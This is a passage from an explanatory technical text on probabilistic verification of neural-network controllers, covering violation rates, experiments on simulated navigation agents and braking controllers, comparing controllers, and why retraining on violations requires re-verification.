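A violation rate of 6% means that 6% of uniformly random states violate the ordering, but the states a car meets are not uniformly random. Suppose 90% of the alert-zone states that a car meets have a speed of at most 0.5, where there are no violations. If the other 10% are spread evenly over the faster half of the zone, where 12% of states violate the ordering, the controller violates it in 1.2% of its decisions. The same controller would violate it in 24% of its decisions in a car that is always fast and close to the obstacle, with s above 0.5 and g below 0.5.

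A verifier can account for this by weighting each part of the region by the probability that the machine is in it. Boetius and colleagues' method accepts any distribution for which it can compute the probability of a box, and the ordinary violation rate is the special case in which all states are equally likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, work with normally distributed inputs, a common model of sensor noise. Their method repeatedly picks the most probable undecided box, samples states in it, and decides where to cut it using mainly the states whose outputs are close to a violation. This produces large boxes that are wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and makes the method up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

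Suppose the braking car's true state is (0.7, 0.25), where the margin is 0.15, and the measured speed and gap each have an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true state complies, but the probability is about 1.4% that the measured values fall in the violating set and the car holds its speed.

The engineer can record the states the car meets over a whole drive, in simulation or on the road, and fit a distribution to them. If the engineer then retrains the controller, the car will drive differently and meet different states, so the old distribution no longer applies.

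Even the right weights give only the chance of a violation per decision. The share of drives that contain a violation also depends on whether violations cluster. Suppose that chance is 0.01% and a drive contains 100 decisions. If violations occur one at a time, about one drive in 100 contains one. The braking car that started at (1, 0.22) violated the ordering five times in a row before it crashed. If violations always came in runs of five, only about one drive in 500 would contain any.

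### 25 controllers that never collided

Corsi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that volume and frequency differ. They trained controllers for Jumping World, a simulated grid in which an agent moves left, right, up or down towards a target. The network receives the target's position, the readings of four obstacle sensors, and the agent's position with random noise of up to half a cell in each direction. The agent must never move in a direction where it detects an obstacle. This rule covers every possible collision, so an agent with a violation rate of 0% cannot collide.

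Corsi and colleagues trained five families of agents, each from a different random starting point, and took five agents from each family at different moments in training. Each of the 25 agents ran through 500 test episodes, or about 120,000 actions, and none collided. But the verifier ProVe found violating states in all five families. The researchers then started new runs from states near the violating ones.

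| Family | Success rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Violation rate | Collisions in runs started near violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 0% | 0.06% | 1.1% |

The researchers give the violation rates, which they call adversarial rates, without a unit. They define them as percentages of the input domain, and the rates for other controllers reach 6.5, so 0.09 has to mean 0.09%, not 9%. They also write that they selected only agents with a success rate of at least 95%, but four of the five families fall below that. The unsuccessful runs ended in endless loops, which the researchers do not count as safety violations.

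Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification finds violations that extensive random sampling misses, but their test episodes evidently did not sample the input domain uniformly. At these violation rates, 120,000 independent uniform draws would have produced between 60 and 108 violations per agent. An action tests the rule only when there is an obstacle next to the agent, but even if only one action in ten did, the 25 agents together should have made more than 200 violating moves. They made none. The episodes followed the agents' own paths, which avoided the violating states, and an agent stuck in a loop kept revisiting the same few cells.

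In Jumping World, roughly 98% of the runs started near violating states had no collision. A violating move there is a collision, so those runs contained no violating decision. The regions of violating states are small, and an agent can pass near one without entering it. A different starting position, a new obstacle layout or a faulty sensor could still take the agent into one, and the ordinary tests don't measure how likely that is.

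The researchers repeated the experiment with a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by distance sensors. The requirements covered some of the possible collisions. The violation rates were higher, between 0.8% and 2.8%, and 1–2% of ordinary runs ended in a collision. Near violating states, the collision rate rose to 17–23%.

### What a violation costs

The size of the violating region and how often the car enters it don't measure the damage. From any violating state, the car holds its speed until it hits the obstacle. In about 65% of these states, the gap is already too small for any controller to stop in time, so the wrong ranking only makes the impact harder. In the other 35%, or 2.1% of the alert zone, braking would have prevented the collision. Another 0.12% of the alert zone, a small triangle of compliant states, also leads to preventable collisions because the car brakes once and then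 holds its speed.

The size of the margin is also a poor guide to the damage. The lowest margin, −0.4, is at (1, 0), where braking can no longer prevent the collision. At (0.8, 0.17), the margin is only −0.03, but the car crashes from there when it could have stopped.

Some violations matter little. Network 2.7 breaks the ACAS Xu requirement in at least 2.35% of the region, but the researchers later accepted this violation because a distant and much slower intruder poses little danger. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a general problem with yes-or-no requirements, which is that an action that is only marginally unsafe, and perhaps acceptable, gets the same "unsafe" verdict as one that poses a severe risk. One remedy is to write several requirements of increasing severity and query each one. For the braking car, a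 stricter query could look only for violating states from which the car could still have stopped.

### Choosing between two controllers

If two controllers each have a witness, the existence query gives no reason to prefer either. This is normal in practice. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked 780 controllers for a small wheeled robot against six requirements, three about collisions and three about turning on the spot forever. All 780 had reached their targets in at least 96% of training runs, but only two had no known violations. The other 778 each had at least one witness, and treating them all as equally bad would discard most of the information in the results.

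Counting violated requirements separates the controllers a little better, though their ranking depends on which requirement matters most. Of the three training algorithms in the study, PPO produced the controllers with the fewest collision violations, but 214 of its 260 controllers could get stuck alternating between left and right turns, compared with 145 of the 260 trained with Reinforce.

The comparison also needs a complete verifier. Amir and colleagues found 2,126 violations with the verifier, but 1,421 when they searched for collisions with a gradient method. Someone who relied on the gradient search would have wrongly concluded that many controllers had no violations.

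For the two controllers that passed, the researchers also used existence queries to measure how close an obstacle directly ahead can be before the robot will no longer move forward. They adjusted the limit on the front sensor and repeated the query until they knew the distance to within a centimetre. One controller needed twice as much room as the other. Both meet the six safety requirements, but the one that needs more room may take longer routes or fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

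Violation rates allow a finer ranking, and Marzari and colleagues give model selection as a reason to count violations. But their intervals for ACAS Xu are too wide to rank the networks. All 34 intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so they do not establish that any of these networks is better than another. Later exact rates show that network 4.9 violates the requirement in a much smaller part of the region (0.15%) than network 5.8 (2.2%).

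The controller with the lower violation rate can cause more avoidable collisions, even when both rates are exact. Suppose a second braking controller holds its speed only when the gap is between 0.3 and 0.4, and brakes everywhere else. Its violation rate is 10%, compared with 6% for the first, and many cars approaching an obstacle will pass through that band. But a car at full speed leaves the band with a gap of at least 0.25 and needs only 0.15 to stop. The second controller therefore never causes a collision that braking from the start would have prevented, while the first causes such collisions from 2.2% of starting states.

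Corsi and colleagues' data on wheeled robots are mixed on this point. Among five controllers trained with PPO, the one with the second-lowest violation rate (1.4%) had the most collisions near its violating states (23%), while the one with the second-highest violation rate (2.1%) had the best success rate (98%). Among four controllers trained with another algorithm, TD3, a higher violation rate always came with more collisions near violating states, from 12% at a violation rate of 1.0% to 34% at 6.5%. Nine controllers are too few to say which pattern is typical.

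A violating state found for one controller is also weak evidence about how another behaves. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the PPO controllers near the violating states of the fifth, only 1–3% of runs ended in a collision, about as many as in ordinary tests. The same four collided in 17–21% of runs started near their own violating states. To compare controllers fairly, an engineer therefore has to run the same queries on each one, because replaying the first controller's violating states on the second would make the second look safer than it is.

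### Retraining on violations

An engineer can train the controller on the witnesses. The engineer adds these violating states to the training data, or starts new training runs from them, and continues until the controller ranks the actions correctly in those states.

Marzari and colleagues' ε-retrain applies a version of this idea during the original training. It builds boxes around the states just before each violation, keeps them, and merges those that are close together. Each new training episode then starts from one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise from a random state. ε shrinks over time so that the agent does not spend all its training on difficult cases. The boxes come only from violations that the agent meets in training, so they can miss violating states that only a verifier would find.

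To check the effect, Marzari and colleagues picked three boxes from a robot navigation task and used a verifier to measure how much of each box led to a collision. Each cell of the table gives the violation rate with ε-retrain, then the rate without it. PPO and TRPO are training algorithms, and the adaptive penalty grows when the agent breaks the requirement too often.

| Training algorithm | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
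|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.007% / 0.012% | 0.011% / 0.017% | 0.22% / 0.59% |
| TRPO | 0.014% / 0.015% | 0.67% / 0.69% | 1% / 0.8% |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | 0.006% / 0.013% | 0% / 0.05% | 0.012% / 0.1% |
| TRPO, adaptive penalty | 0.0004% / 0.00005% | 0.007% / 0.012% | 0.46% / 0.58% |

The method did better in ten of the twelve comparisons and worse in two. With TRPO, the rate in the third box was 1% with the method and 0.8% without it. With TRPO and the adaptive penalty, the rate in the first box was eight times as high with the method, although both figures are tiny. Several of the improvements are also small, such as 0.67% with the method against 0.69% without it, and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages.

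Results on other tasks were also uneven. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, ε-retrain cut the share of training steps that broke the limit from 57% to 4% for PPO with the adaptive penalty. In a power-grid task, it raised the share of steps with a violation from 44% to 59%.

### Why a repair needs a new proof

The three boxes cover only a small part of the robot's possible states, so their rates cannot show whether violations have appeared elsewhere. They could have, because a network uses the same weights for every state, and changing them to correct the ranking at one state also changes the scores at many others.

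An extreme example shows how badly this can go. Suppose retraining changes the braking car's score for holding speed from ReLU(s − g) to ReLU(g − s). At the old witness, (1, 0), the margin rises from −0.4 to 0.6, and every other state that used to violate the ordering now complies. But at (0, 1) the margin falls from 0.6 to −0.4. The violating set is now the mirror image of the old one and still fills 6% of the zone. An engineer who tested only the old witnesses would report a complete repair. (The new violations happen to be harmless, since they affect slow cars with plenty of room, but the old witnesses wouldn't reveal that either.)

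Real training produces less clear-cut versions of the same effect. Corsi and colleagues compared versions of a Jumping World agent saved 20 updates apart near the end of training. The versions performed almost equally well in tests, but their violating states were in different parts of the grid. The researchers warn that retraining on one part may push the violations into another. Amir and colleagues looked for controllers that had satisfied a requirement and then lost it with more training. They checked 52 families of controllers per algorithm against two requirements about endless turning, and found 21 such cases for a variant of the deep Q-network, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

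After a repair, the engineer therefore has to run the universal query again on the whole region, including the parts that an earlier run had proved. If the query returns a new witness, the engineer has to retrain and check again, and this cycle is not guaranteed to end. The old witnesses are still useful as a quick first test, since a controller that fails on any of them needs no further checking.

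The alternative is to leave the network's weights unchanged and let a simpler rule take over where the network fails. Everything the verifier has already proved about the network then still holds. Corsi and colleagues point out that this works best when the violating states form one connected area, because the rule then has to intervene only there.

Such a rule needs a map of the violating set, and recent work tries to keep these maps simple. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use a collection of decision trees to propose boxes that seem to contain only states with a given output, such as a violation. They then test each box on new random samples and keep it only if every sample has that output. To be 99% confident that at least 99% of a box is violating, the method needs

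ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 459 samples

A map like this helps an engineer see where the controller fails, but it is risky as the boundary for a safety rule because it can leave out violating states. The safe choice is to have the rule take over wherever the verifier has not proved that the controller complies. For the braking car, with squares of side 1/16, the rule would take over in the wholly violating and mixed squares, which make up 8.6% of the alert zone. Finer squares would bring that share closer to 6% but would require more queries.
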